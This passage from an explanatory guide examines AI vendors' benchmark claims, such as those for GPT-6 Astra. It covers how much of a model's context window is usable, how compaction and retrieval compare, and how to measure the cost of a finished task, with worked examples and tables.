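OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and compared it mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table applies the procedure to that pair. The older model's price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the claim about tokens and cost comes from the company's *Using GPT-6*.

| What OpenAI stated | What it left out | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Both model pages: a window of 1,050,000 tokens | How much of the window each model uses well | Accuracy at several input lengths |
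| OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% in about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% in about 75 | Effort settings, tokens and steps per task | Tokens and time for both models at each effort level |
| Mind2Web, a test of web browsing: 1.9 times faster | How much came from an update to the scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol's time in the updated scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-3: 99.9%, against 7.8% | Which harness GPT-5.6 Sol used | Both models' scores in the default harness |
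| Better results with "substantially fewer output tokens" and a lower estimated cost per task | The number of tokens | Token counts per task, failed attempts included |
| $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens | Higher prices above 272,000 input tokens; GPT-5.6 Sol's $4 and $20 | Both model pages, and the end date of the older model's promotional price |
| Two long-context scores for each model | Scores for other developers' models | The same test on those models |

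OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates desktop software. On this test, Astra took 40 minutes, down 47% from 75, and scored 6.9 points higher. But according to the footnotes and table labels, OpenAI simulated the times and used only a subset of tasks that works without the internet. The score also gives partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra finished.

Astra's shorter time could come from taking fewer steps, writing fewer tokens at each step, or running on faster hardware. Only the first two would be gains in token efficiency, and the time alone doesn't show which of these occurred. OpenAI also lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% but gives no time for it, so the speed comparison covers only OpenAI's models.

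An accurate summary would be that, in OpenAI's simulation on an offline part of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra earned 6.9 points more partial credit than GPT-5.6 Sol in 47% less time, with each model at the effort setting where it scored highest. This result isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 89.3%, which is from OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on that version.

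Astra's large gains on some tests did not carry over to the Intelligence Index, a broader average on which it scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. On a test of attacks on recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote in the announcement, however, a limit of 300 turns held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. That reduces Astra's advantage from a factor of seven to about three.

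### What a longer window changes

Developers and reporters often say that a context window can hold an entire codebase. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* used the phrase for a 400,000-token window, and The News International uses it for Fable 5.2's million-token window. Estimates of how much code this means vary. Google's documentation equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines, while TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers* gave 30,000 in 2024. At those rates, GPT-6 Astra's maximum input holds between 28,000 and 46,000 lines. If GPT-5.2's window also had to hold up to 128,000 tokens of output, it had room for between 8,000 and 14,000 lines of input. The 16,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt for Epoch AI would fit in GPT-6 Astra's maximum input, but not in the space GPT-5.2 would have left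 after reserving room for that output.

When a codebase fits in the context window, the model can trace a function through every file that uses it without first guessing which files matter. Larger projects still need search or several agents. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. Each agent typically has its own context window, so the size of the project is weak evidence of how much one model can read at once.

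A large context window also helps with long case files. At Anthropic's rough rate of 500 pages for 200,000 tokens, 922,000 tokens hold about 2,300 pages. A lawyer could load a 2,000-page file and ask whether any invoice contradicts a witness statement, even if the two documents are 1,800 pages apart and share no obvious search term. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that requires finding facts across several documents. A model could do well on this test by searching effectively, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the window.

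A longer window lets an agent take more steps before the scaffold has to cut the history. The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, would fill a 200,000-token input at its 96th request and GPT-6 Astra's 922,000-token input at its 457th. OpenAI's higher prices would start at the 133rd request.

Using the whole window can be wasteful. Over 457 requests, this agent would send about 213 million input tokens. If the scaffold cut the history back to 10,000 tokens after every 96 requests, the total would be about 46 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. Caching makes both versions cheaper, but it may still be worth compacting long before the window is full.

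### When the window fills

Once the history no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold has to remove something before the agent can continue. It could drop the oldest messages, but those often contain the user's original request. With compaction, the scaffold opens a new window containing the standing instructions, the model's summary of the work and often the last few messages, which makes the KV cache for the old history useless.

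A 10,000-token summary is about 1% as long as a 900,000-token history. OpenAI warns that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that has lost the reason a fix failed may try the same fix again. The losses add up because each new summary condenses the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

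With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its coding product. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so the software doesn't have to summarize them again each time. Earlier windows also remain searchable, so if the notes omit a test result, the model can look it up in the original messages and tool outputs.

The method was experimental at launch, and users had to switch it on in a settings file. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The method fails when the model doesn't detect that something is missing, because it then won't search for it. Anyone who uses Astra through a different scaffold may not have the feature.

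Google claims that Neon handles compaction reliably in long sessions but gives no figure. A user can test this by giving an agent 20 specific facts early in a task, letting the scaffold compact the history three times, and then assigning work that depends on those facts. Running the same test on Astra with the notes on and off would show how much the notes contribute.

### When to fetch selected passages

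The alternative to reading everything is retrieval, in which software searches a collection and puts only the matching passages into the window. In the TechTarget article, Ian Beaver, chief scientist at the software company Verint, said that using more than a few hundred thousand tokens generally didn't improve answers, because a database query or search had usually selected the material already. He was talking about 2024 models, and long-context scores have risen a great deal since then, so the case for retrieval now depends less on accuracy and more on size, cost and upkeep.

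Retrieval is necessary when the collection is larger than the window, and it is the better choice when each answer depends on a few easily found passages. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, sending an 800,000-token archive with a question costs $16. With caching, the first request costs $20 to store the archive, and later requests that read it from the cache cost $1.60 each. Sending only 20,000 relevant tokens costs $0.20 without caching, and the answer starts sooner.

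Retrieval also suits collections that change often. An edit near the start of an archive invalidates most of its cache, whereas a search index has to be updated only for the edited document. The search software can also leave out documents that a particular user isn't allowed to see.

Irrelevant files can also do harm. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6* that Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear guidance in one file can make it stop early. Loading fewer files reduces that risk.

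Reading everything works better than searching when the answer depends on the whole collection or on something that is absent. For example, if a company wants to know which of its 300 contracts lack a termination clause, a search for "termination" returns the contracts that have one. Contradictions between documents are also hard to find by search because nobody knows in advance which two passages to compare.

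Agents often combine the methods by searching, reading the most promising files in full, and then searching again with what they have learned. OpenAI still lists file search among GPT-6 Astra's tools, despite the model's million-token window.

A team can choose between the methods for a particular collection by running about 50 real questions with known answers through both. For each wrong answer from retrieval, the team should check whether the search fetched the necessary passage. A missing passage means the search needs work. If the passage was there, the model misread it, and a longer input is unlikely to help.

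## Testing how much of the window a model can use

A model's error rate in reading a passage depends on the length of the input and on what the question requires. Epoch AI estimated that the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 80% accuracy up to about 877,000 tokens, averaged over two moderately hard tests. On a harder version of one of those tests, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Estimates of usable length should therefore be reported with the test and accuracy threshold used.

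### Five kinds of test

The simplest test, needle in a haystack, dates from 2023. The tester puts one out-of-place sentence (the needle) into a long run of unrelated essays and asks the model about it. Another early result, which became known as "lost in the middle", was that models struggled with information in the middle of a long input (Roig, 2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*).

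That weakness doesn't appear in every test. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, tried 11 needle positions on 18 models from 2025 and earlier, and found no notable difference between positions. But when the models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning, so position is still worth varying in a test.

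Needle tests are easy partly because the question and the needle usually share words. A variant called NoLiMa removes this overlap. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki, so this variant also tests general knowledge.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart. The model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for the same kind of thing several times, such as a poem about rain. It must then reproduce one particular answer, such as the third poem. The test has versions with 2, 4 and 8 of these similar answers, called needles, and only one is correct.

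In GraphWalks, a model has to follow links through a long list of one-way connections between points labelled with meaningless strings of characters. In one kind of question, the model must list the points that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Searching the input for the starting point finds only the first step, because each later step depends on the one before. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the answers with F1, which combines the share of listed points that are right with the share of right points that the model listed. If the correct answer has 10 points and the model lists 8 of them plus 2 wrong ones, its F1 is 80%.

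Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model has understood a story. The answer to a question may depend on several scenes, so finding one sentence isn't enough. Its longest inputs are 192,000 tokens.

The most demanding of the five, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), has a model act as an agent while its history grows. It simulates services such as email, online shops and course websites. In one task, the agent must find every final exam in a student's emails and course announcements and enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers lengthen the task by adding courses and messages without changing the instructions. A script checks the finished spreadsheet and marks the run as a pass or a fail.

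LOCA-bench measures length as the number of tokens needed to print all the relevant information in its simulated services. This can differ a lot from the number of tokens in an agent's window, because the agent may read some of that information twice and some of it never.

### Reading off an 80% length

Epoch AI reduced each model's scores at several input lengths to one number. It plotted accuracy against the logarithm of input length, so that each tenfold increase in length takes up the same distance on the axis. It then fitted a straight line and found the length at which the line crosses 80% accuracy.

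Suppose a model scores 96% at 10,000 tokens and 84% at 100,000. Its accuracy falls 12 points for each tenfold increase in length. It has 4 more points to lose before it reaches 80%, which takes a third of a tenfold increase:

100,000 × 10^(4/12) ≈ 215,000 tokens

Small errors in the scores can greatly change the 80% length, which is the context length at which a model's score falls to 80%. With 100 questions at each length, a score of 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the true score at 100,000 tokens were 87%, the 80% length would be about 600,000 tokens, but a true score of 81% would put it at about 117,000.

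Epoch AI applied the method in 2025 to Fiction.liveBench and the 2-needle version of MRCR, and averaged the two lengths for each model.

| Model | Stated window | 80% length | Share of window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,500 | 1.3% |
| o3 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 1,000,000 | 877,000 | 88% |

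Llama 4 Scout had the largest window in this table but the shortest 80% length, at 464 tokens, and o3 used its 200,000-token window far better than GPT-4.1 used its million-token window. Llama 4 Scout could still have been useful on longer inputs, because the measured length depends heavily on the threshold when accuracy falls slowly. For example, a model that scores 81% at 500 tokens and 75% at 500,000 has an 80% length of about 1,600 tokens and a 75% length of 500,000.

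The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also uncertain because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. Values beyond that length are extrapolated, which Epoch AI itself considers less reliable. Averaging can also hide disagreement between the tests. For example, a model with an 80% length of 20,000 tokens on Fiction.liveBench and 1,700,000 on MRCR would average 860,000.

Of the 56 models with any results, 26 had a score on only one of the two tests. Epoch AI estimated the missing score from the general relationship between the tests, which explains only 37% of the variation. Some results also look unstable. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with the date 25 March in their names, have 80% lengths of about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens.

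A straight line also can't represent a sudden collapse. In Roig's tests, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 scored 93.3% at 32,000 tokens and 85.8% at 128,000. A line through those two scores crosses 80% at about 377,000 tokens, but the model scored only 37.7% at 200,000. The method is much safer for finding a crossing between two tested lengths than for predicting one beyond them.

### Why accuracy falls

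One possible reason is the way attention is calculated. Suppose one earlier token matters and has a score of 10, while n other tokens have a score of 0. The weight of the important token is then e^10 / (e^10 + n). With 10,000 other tokens it gets 69% of the weight, with 100,000 it gets 18%, and with a million it gets 2%. Real models have many heads and layers and can learn higher scores, so they don't follow this curve. But in a longer text, a relevant token generally needs a higher score relative to the others to get the same weight.

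Similar passages cause a different problem. If eight poems match a request equally well, each gets an eighth of the weight, and the model has to use some other clue, such as their order, to choose the right one. Hong and colleagues tested this with a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. They added distractors, which were sentences about a professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

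The surrounding text affects performance even when it has nothing to do with the question. All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the essays than when they left them in order. The researchers couldn't explain this, or why performance declines as inputs get longer. They work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if long inputs look unreliable.

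Too little training on long texts can also lower accuracy, as can sparse attention that selects the wrong parts of the text. Some recorded errors occur because the model used up its output limit on reasoning and gave no answer.

In agents, the decline takes forms that a question-and-answer test wouldn't reveal. Zeng and colleagues describe four:

- **Incomplete reasoning across sources.** An agent collected exam details from course announcements but ignored those in the emails.
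- **Forgotten instructions.** An agent had orders to keep the column names of an existing file, but never opened the file and invented its own.
- **Stopping early.** An agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found no match and concluded that none existed.
- **Altered facts.** An agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

### How far it falls

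Four studies from 2026 measured the decline in more detail. They tested models from the first half of the year or earlier, so the patterns they found are a better guide to today's models than the scores.

ATLAS covers 26 models, eight abilities and 6,438 test items, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. For each ability, Huang and colleagues plot score against length and take the curve's average height. They use a linear scale for length, so lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens account for half of the result, and the score at 8,000 tokens counts for less than half a percent. They then combine three groups of tests with a harmonic mean, which penalises a weak group. A model scoring 90, 90 and 30 would get 54, compared with 70 under an ordinary average.

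Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led up to 128,000 tokens, with 77.8 against 77.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude led up to a million, with 70.5 against 68.5. Models that reason before answering generally lost less, although the study can't show that reasoning was the cause.

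Scores for retrieval and question answering declined most, and scores for understanding code declined less in many models. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but its score for learning from examples was still 98 over the full range. Part of its decline came from how the testers shortened inputs. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, and the testers cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model. This could remove the one passage that a retrieval question needed but leave thousands of examples to learn from. Shortened inputs don't explain every decline, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has a million-token window and its retrieval score still fell from 85 to 50.

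Performance on controlled exercises also only weakly predicted performance on practical tasks, such as answering questions from documents and understanding code. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on the exercises and 12th on the practical tasks, while Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the exercises and 6th on the practical tasks.

The largest of the four studies by token count, at 172 billion, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents. Roig, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database with templates, so he knew every correct answer without needing a person or another model to judge. He tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. The median loss from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points.

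Some of Roig's questions were about people or things that don't appear in the documents, so any specific answer had to be made up. GLM 4.5, the best model at 32,000 tokens, made up answers to 1.2% of these questions at that length and 3.2% at 128,000. The lowest rate at 200,000 tokens was 10.3%, but GLM 4.5 wasn't tested at that length, so it's fairer to compare each model with itself. Across the three lengths, Qwen3 Next's rate rose from 7.0% to 8.0% and then 10.3%, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7.0% to 13.8% and then 69.5%.

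LOCA-bench showed the steepest decline. It has 15 tasks, each with five versions at each of seven lengths, for a total of 525 test cases. The table gives the share of tasks completed at four of those lengths.

| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
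| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

A full window can explain some of these failures. At the 128K setting, Claude's runs totaled about 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and the scaffold dropped the oldest material. Gemini's runs totaled about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window, yet it failed nearly four in five tasks. From the 96K setting onwards, most models read no more as the amount of available material grew.

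Compaction, or summarising the history, changed the scores of the three models tested with it by less than 3 points in either direction, which is within the noise for 75 runs. Letting the model write a short program that calls the tools helped more, raising scores by 6 to 15 points. The program can search every page of a catalogue and return only the matches, so most of the text never enters the window. More elaborate scaffolds don't always help, though. Claude completed 34.0% of the tasks in the basic scaffold but only 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent scaffold, where it often delegated work to other agents without giving them the tools they needed.

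### What a near-perfect retrieval score leaves open

The newest models have almost solved some of the older tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on 8-needle MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%, so Astra made about a seventh as many errors in the longer range. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks between 256,000 and a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

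These are large improvements, but they don't show which model is better with long inputs. OpenAI lists MRCR scores only for its own two models, and Neon's result comes from a different test. Astra also scored 100%, so the test can't measure any improvement by its successor at that length. To compare later versions, testers will need harder questions, such as ones with more near-identical passages.

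Even 96.3% may be too low for work that depends on many passages. If a task requires 20 separate lookups and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.963²⁰, or 47%. In practice, errors may cluster in confusing documents, which would raise the chance of a flawless result.

MRCR tests only whether a model can find and reproduce a passage that is in the text. Combining information from many passages is harder. In Roig's study, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 93% of questions about single documents with 32,000 tokens of context and 82% with 200,000. On questions that required counting, adding up or comparing across documents, its score fell from 93% to 61% over the same range.

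Recognising that an answer is missing is also a separate skill. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts that were in the documents, but made up answers to 53% of the questions about facts that weren't. It would have scored well on a retrieval test, but a lawyer couldn't have relied on it to check contracts for missing clauses.

### Separating length from difficulty

A longer test is often also harder. In GraphWalks, more tokens mean a larger network with more links to follow, so a falling score could come from the length of the text or the size of the problem. This doesn't undermine a high score such as Neon's, because the model handled both. LOCA-bench has the same ambiguity to a lesser degree. Its instructions stay fixed, but checking 40 courses takes an agent more work than checking 5.

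Hong and colleagues kept the question and the relevant text fixed and added only irrelevant text. In one experiment, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or an extract of about 300 tokens with everything they needed. All the model families did much better with the extract, so the questions weren't too hard. Reasoning raised scores in both conditions but didn't close the gap.

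The opposite approach is to hold the length constant. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, asked models to find the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 made-up words (128,000 tokens). Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort succeeded 97% of the time. Its success rate fell to 1% when the list also contained eight scattered decoys, each in order except for one swapped pair. With the same kind of decoys placed next to the correct sequence, the rate was 98%, perhaps because the cluster made the sequence easier to locate.

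The effect was weaker in word lists from real documents, where the same model scored 61% without decoys, 49% with scattered decoys and 93% with clustered ones. In another variation, the researchers used shorter made-up words to fit 60,000 into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 92% to 10%. Inputs with the same number of tokens can therefore require very different amounts of searching.

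Many of the failures in this study happened mainly because the models used up their output limit of 16,000 tokens while reasoning, and had little to do with reading. On the basic task, GPT-5.4 scored 62% with that limit and 92% with a limit of 128,000. The harder versions were harder at every limit, but the size of the gap depended partly on how much reasoning the testers allowed. A short program could solve every version of this puzzle, so an agent that can run code might pass where the model alone fails.

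To measure both effects, a tester can vary length and difficulty separately. These invented scores come from a test with 2 or 8 similar passages:

| | 20,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 similar passages | 98% | 94% |
| 8 similar passages | 90% | 70% |

The full table shows that length alone lowers the score by 4 points and the extra passages alone lower it by 8. Together they lower it by 28, from 98% to 70%, which is 16 points more than the sum of their separate effects. A test that became harder as it got longer would show only the 28-point fall, and a reader might attribute all of it to length.

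### A short test protocol

The following procedure measures usable length for a particular kind of work:

1. Choose the accuracy the work requires, such as 80%, before running anything.
2. Write at least 100 questions with known answers about the kind of documents the model will read. Include single facts, near-identical passages, questions that combine several documents, and questions whose answer is missing.
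3. Run each question with only the relevant passages. Remove or repair questions that the model fails here, because length can't be the cause. For a missing answer, use a short extract that doesn't contain it.
4. Add other documents from the same collection until the input reaches 8,000, 32,000, 128,000, 512,000 and 900,000 tokens, or as far as the model's maximum input allows. Check that they don't contain another correct answer, and vary the position of the relevant passages.
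5. When comparing models, give them the same text, since their tokenizers may count it differently. Keep the reasoning effort the same for each model at every length, and set a generous output limit. Count refusals and answers cut off by the limit separately from wrong answers.
6. Report the score for each length and type of question. Take the usable length as the longest tested length at which the model, there and at every shorter length, still reaches the chosen accuracy.
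7. For an agent, also run complete tasks in the scaffold it will use, with a small and a large amount of material to search. Check the finished work with a script where possible.

Asking 100 questions at each of the five lengths would cost about $3,000 in input tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Asking all the questions about one cached text per length would cost about a ninth as much, but the results would depend heavily on those five texts.

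Suppose a model scores 95%, 93%, 90%, 82% and 71% at the five lengths, with 100 independent questions at each. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the 90% score at 128,000 tokens and 8 points for the 82% score at 512,000. The model's usable length at 80% accuracy is therefore at least 128,000 tokens and may be 512,000. If the score at 512,000 stayed at 82%, it would take about 1,400 questions at that length to reduce the margin of error to 2 points, the gap between the score and the 80% threshold.

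## Measuring the cost of a finished task

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5's standard prices were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% below Claude Opus 4.8's $5 and $25. But Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that Sonnet 5 cost about 15% more per task than Opus 4.8 because it used many more tokens. Some business customers similarly complained that Claude Fable 5 used up their token budgets or left them with large bills, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026).

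### From tokens to a bill

Most of a bill comes from three types of token, each with its own price:

cost per attempt = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Output includes reasoning tokens. Some developers also charge extra for storing new input in the cache. Anthropic adds 25%, so on Fable 5 new input that an agent will reread costs $12.50 per million tokens instead of $10.

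If the customer repeats failed attempts until one succeeds:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $4. A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at $3.33 per finished task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls this calculation "cost-of-pass" in a July 2026 note on metrics.

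The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, but a model may solve some tasks every time and others never. Suppose the model attempts each task once for $30 and reliably solves 80% of them, and an engineer finishes each of the others for $500. The average cost is $30 + 0.2 × $500 = $130 per task, but the formula would give $30 / 0.8 = $37.50.

Averaging success rates before calculating costs causes another error. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and the model succeeds every time on one task and 20% of the time on another. Dividing $1 by the average success rate of 60% gives $1.67, but the tasks cost $1 and $5 to finish, an average of $3. It's safer to work out each task's cost before averaging.

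Checking whether an attempt succeeded adds to the cost. Automatic tests can check code cheaply, but a person may need an hour to check a report. If an attempt costs $30, a check costs $50 and 80% of attempts succeed, a finished task costs ($30 + $50) / 0.8 = $100 on average. Halving the model's price would lower that to about $81.

### Cached input in a long session

Because an agent rereads its history at every step, cached input can cost more than everything else combined. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a price of $1 per million cached tokens. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic cut this to $0.25 and left the other prices unchanged.

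In a hypothetical session of 200 steps, an agent rereads 300,000 cached tokens at each step, or 60 million in total. It also stores 500,000 tokens of new input in the cache and writes 200,000 tokens of output.

| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached input | 60,000,000 | $60.00 | $15.00 |
| New input, stored in the cache | 500,000 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Output | 200,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
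| **One attempt** | | **$76.25** | **$31.25** |
| **Finished task at 80% success** | | **$95.31** | **$39.06** |

The session costs 59% less on Fable 5.1, even though the headline prices for input and output are unchanged. Without caching, the 60 million tokens would cost $600 on either model.

These savings disappear if the cache expires. Anthropic's standard storage lasts five minutes. If the agent waits longer than that for a test to finish, it has to store its 300,000 tokens again, which costs $3.75 on Fable 5.1, 50 times the 7.5 cents for a cached read. One-hour storage costs $20 per million tokens, which would add $3.75 to this session, so it roughly pays for itself if it prevents a single expiry.

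A new version may also use more tokens than the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index and found that Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The average cost per task rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. At the old cache price, it would have risen 64%, to about $5.16. The saving of about $1.40 implies that Fable 5.1 read roughly 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

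Whether a customer gains from the change depends on their mix of tokens. Even with 1.7 times the output, the 200-step session would cost $38.25 on Fable 5.1, half what it cost on Fable 5. But a customer who asks short questions that need long reasoning pays mostly for output, and their bill could rise by nearly 70%.

### Holding the score or the spending constant

The 20% increase for Fable 5.1 came with a score 4 points higher than Fable 5's. METR's note describes two comparisons that separate quality from expenditure, which can mean money, tokens or time. *Score at fixed expenditure* compares the models' scores on the same budget. *Expenditure at fixed score* compares the least that each model has to spend to reach a target score.

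The second comparison reverses the result for Fable 5.1. At xhigh effort, one level below the maximum, it scored 65 for $2.72 per task, while Fable 5 scored 62 for $3.14. A customer satisfied with a score of 62 could therefore pay at least 13% less with the newer model.

The table shows how large the difference can be, using Claude Opus 5's results on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Higher ratings are better. The costs and ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

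| Model and effort | Cost per task | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | $22.30 | 1574 |
| Opus 5, high | $10.41 | 1606 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | $14.26 | 1693 |
| Opus 5, max | $17.79 | 1720 |

With each model at its best setting, Opus 5 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5. At Fable 5's rating of 1574, Opus 5 is at least 53% cheaper. The 53% is a minimum because the cheapest Opus 5 setting that matches Fable 5 is high, which exceeds 1574, while medium reached only 1470. With a fixed budget of $22.30, Opus 5 leads by 146 points.

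Comparing scores at a fixed budget can mislead because scores on many tasks keep rising as the budget grows, so a result at $5 per task may not hold at $50. Comparing costs at a fixed score isn't possible if one of the models can't reach that score. METR notes that new models tend to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an older model might not reach at any price. If version 1 never gets above 60% and version 2 reaches 80%, a cost ratio at 60% doesn't show the main improvement. This problem can be avoided by reporting the cost at two or three scores and marking those that the older model never reached.

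### Checking claims of token efficiency

OpenAI told business customers that it had trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and that this lowered the cost per task. Independent measurements support the claim about tokens, but whether Astra costs less per task depends on which model it is compared with.

Artificial Analysis is the main source of these measurements. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its cost per task in June as the total cost of running the Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a later version as a weighted average that includes cached input, cache storage and reasoning. The total includes failed attempts but no retries, so the metric gives the cost of an attempted task, which is lower than the cost of a finished one.

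When a developer changes all of a model's token prices by the same factor, dividing the change in cost per task by that factor gives the change in token use, weighted by price. The table shows the results for four comparisons at maximum effort. The two for Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the one for Opus 5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

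| Comparison | Token price | Cost per task | Implied token use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Intelligence Index | 2.5× | 1.6× | 0.64× |
| Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Coding Agent Index | 2.5× | 1.15× | 0.46× |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5, Intelligence Index | 0.5× | 0.74× | 1.48× |
| Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, Intelligence Index | 0.6× | 1.15× | 1.92× |

Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its price per token was 2.5 times as high, so it needed to use 60% fewer to cost the same. A raw token count can also overstate the savings. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding tests. That should have made it about 17% cheaper, but it cost about 15% more, probably because it saved mostly on cheap cached tokens and less on expensive output tokens.

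Astra also scored higher than Sol on the coding tests, 62 to 55. If those scores were success rates, a finished task would cost about $11.40 with Astra and $11.20 with Sol, so most of the price difference would disappear. This conversion is rough because the index averages several different tests.

Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices for new input and output, and both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task while Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra generated 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1. At $50 per million tokens, Astra's output cost about $1.35 per task. Input accounted for the rest, so comparing only output tokens leaves out more than half of Astra's cost.

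Lower token use can also mean that a model stopped too soon. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, and Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. A drop in token use is better evidence of efficiency if the score on the same test did not fall.

Anthropic said that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5's capabilities at half the price. The price per token was half, but Opus 5 used about 48% more tokens by the weighted measure, so the cost per task fell by only 26%, from $2.75 to $2.03. Opus 4.8 had the same token prices as Opus 5 and cost $1.80 per task, but Opus 5 could outperform it for less money at the high and xhigh settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer whose financial modelling took a third fewer turns and 60% less time than with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can still cost more at maximum effort, since the customer averaged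 over effort levels and used different tasks.

Similar offsets occurred in earlier releases. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) found that Opus 4.5 used 60% more tokens than Opus 4.1, which would have cancelled a price cut of 37.5%. Anthropic cut the price by more than that, so the total cost still fell. Opus 4.7 kept Opus 4.6's prices but cost 30% to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

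### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

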